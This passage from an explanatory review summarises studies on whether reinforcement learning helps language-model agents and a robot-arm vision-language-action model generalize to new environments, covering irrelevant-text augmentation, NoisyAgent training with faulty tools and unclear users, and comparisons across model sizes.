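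Every score fell in Liu and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict the small average gain that Xi and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues' starting model had already trained on three of the four environments, so its scores had more room to fall. This can't be the only reason for the difference, because its score also fell in Sokoban, which was not in that training. The two studies also used different model families.

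### Irrelevant details in the observations

Liu and colleagues then changed the first property directly. In half of the training attempts, they added text unrelated to the task to the observations. An agent that had to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a page from WebShop. The goal, the available actions and the reward stayed the same, much as in visual augmentation.

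Liu and colleagues compared training with and without added irrelevant text in 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment. The added text raised the success rate in 11, lowered it in three and left one unchanged, with an average gain of 2.8 percentage points. The largest gains were in tests on WebShop and ALFWorld. Performance in the training environment hardly changed. Too much irrelevant text made the task hard to learn, so they advise adding more until performance in the training environment starts to fall.

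The method reduced the drop in performance, but in 14 of the 15 combinations the agent still did worse in the test environment than before reinforcement learning. The experiment also doesn't prove that rich environments are better for training, because irrelevant text makes observations more varied as well as longer. The variety alone might discourage an agent from relying on the exact format of its training environment, as it did with Lin and colleagues' random command names.

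Supervised fine-tuning of the starting model also limited how much performance fell in other environments, but only in those included in the fine-tuning data. An earlier version of the model had only brief reinforcement learning in WebShop and no supervised fine-tuning. Training in Sokoban lowered that version's WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0%, but lowered the fine-tuned version's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The fine-tuning data did not include Sokoban, and after reinforcement learning in WebShop, the fine-tuned version's Sokoban success rate fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The Sokoban success rate of the version without fine-tuning stayed almost the same.

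The other choice was whether the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. An agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it trained and acted with reasoning, but only 1.0% when it did both without reasoning. In ALFWorld, reasoning made much less difference, and one version did slightly better without it. In three of the five comparisons on Sokoban, agents without reasoning did better.

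### Noisy users and tools

In the tests described so far, the tools worked and users expressed themselves clearly. *Learning to Act under Noise* introduced NoisyAgent, a method that trains agents with faulty tools and unclear users. A simulated user might be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant information. A tool might return an error, or an answer that is truncated, misleading or full of unnecessary detail. A separate language model introduces these faults without changing the task.

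The program chooses the user's noisy behaviour before the task starts and keeps it for the whole episode, so an agent can notice that a user is vague and ask more questions. Tool faults affect random individual calls, so retrying a call may work.

NoisyAgent generates 64 attempts at each task and adds noise to at most half of them. It calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. The table shows the effect of this separation in a hypothetical example with equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts, where 60% of the clean attempts and 20% of the noisy ones succeed.

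| Attempt | Advantage, all attempts together | Advantage, calculated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, successful | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Clean, failed | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| Noisy, successful | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Noisy, failed | −0.82 | −0.50 |

With separate groups, the agent learns more from a rare success under difficult conditions and is penalized less for a failure that a broken tool may have caused.

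Training starts without noise. For each type of noise, the program then compares the success rates of clean and noisy attempts. When the difference falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes that type more severe and more common. This schedule resembles the automatic domain randomisation used for the robot hand.

The experiments tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies, and on food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. The table shows the average success rate over these six areas, in percent. The baseline is training without noise using GSPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on.

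| Model and training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, starting model | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| 8 billion, GSPO | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| 8 billion, NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| 32 billion, starting model | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| 32 billion, GSPO | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| 32 billion, NoisyAgent | 32.1 | 37.7 |

NoisyAgent beat GSPO in every area, with and without noise. The method made the models more robust, but noise in the test still lowered their scores by 4 to 6 percentage points. In noisy shop tasks, the smaller NoisyAgent model made fewer tool calls than the GSPO model (11.4 per episode, compared with 13.7) and wrote about twice as much text to users.

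The researchers then removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on food delivery.

| Version | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Noise at a fixed level, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise in training | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered by far the most. The schedule added only 1.5 points with noise, whichever way the comparison was made, and less without it. An agent trained with noise in every attempt learned very little and did worse in the noisy test than an agent trained without noise. This result resembles the Indoor-Training Effect, and it also fits the explanation that noise slows learning.

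The test covers the same two broad sources of noise as the training, and language models simulated the users in both. The results therefore show that training can prepare agents for kinds of fault their designers anticipated, but not how agents would cope with a new kind, such as a tool whose commands change after an update.

### Models that control a robot arm

A *vision-language-action model* applies the same approach to robots. It receives a camera image and an instruction and produces motor commands. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenVLA, which is built around a language model with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA divides the range of each motor command into 256 steps and represents each step as a token, the unit of text that a language model produces, so it can generate movements the same way it generates words.

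The task, run in simulation, was to pick up an object and put it on or in another one. Training varied the table, the object and the starting positions, as in domain randomisation. For supervised fine-tuning, a motion-planning program supplied up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance stopped improving at about 16,000. Reinforcement learning used PPO after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The robot received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly.

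Both methods did about equally well under the training conditions, but reinforcement learning did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. The researchers then tested three kinds of change separately.

| Kind of change | Examples | Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | New tables, textures laid over the image | About the same |
| Semantic | New objects, new containers, rephrased instructions | Better, especially with new objects |
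| Execution | New starting positions, object moved during the task | Much better |

The difference in execution probably arises because reinforcement learning lets the robot learn from its own mistakes. The motion planner doesn't miss, so its demonstrations never show what to do after a failed grasp. During reinforcement learning, the robot often misses and gets more reward if it recovers. Recordings show that its movements covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the demonstrations did. When someone moved the object mid-task, the supervised policy kept moving towards the old position. It also kept trying to grasp one unfamiliar object that it was already holding.

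Trial and error gives no comparable advantage for vision, because the robot's actions don't change the table's texture. Both methods trained on the same 16 tables, and Liu and colleagues suggest that neither added visual robustness beyond what that variety provided. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a large advantage under visual changes, but they trained on cards of only one colour.

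All the demonstrations came from a planner, so the study doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning would do as well with demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries. Results from Lin and colleagues and from Hou and colleagues suggest this is worth trying. The study also covers only one task and includes no tests on a physical robot.

### Model size

These studies used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, while the strongest commercial agents probably use much larger ones. Two studies compared model sizes. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the average gain in other environments was 3.3 points with 3 billion parameters and 3.4 with 7 billion. NoisyAgent's advantage over GSPO in noisy tests was 3.8 points with 8 billion parameters and 4.7 with 32 billion.

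Neither comparison shows the problem disappearing as models grow, but both cover a narrow range of sizes. Averages can also hide large differences. For example, training on BabyAI had opposite effects on the two models' WebShop scores. A larger model may follow unfamiliar instructions more reliably from the start, so reinforcement learning would have less room to improve its performance and could reduce it more. Testing this would require giving models of very different sizes the same training and comparing each model's scores before and after in environments left out of that training.
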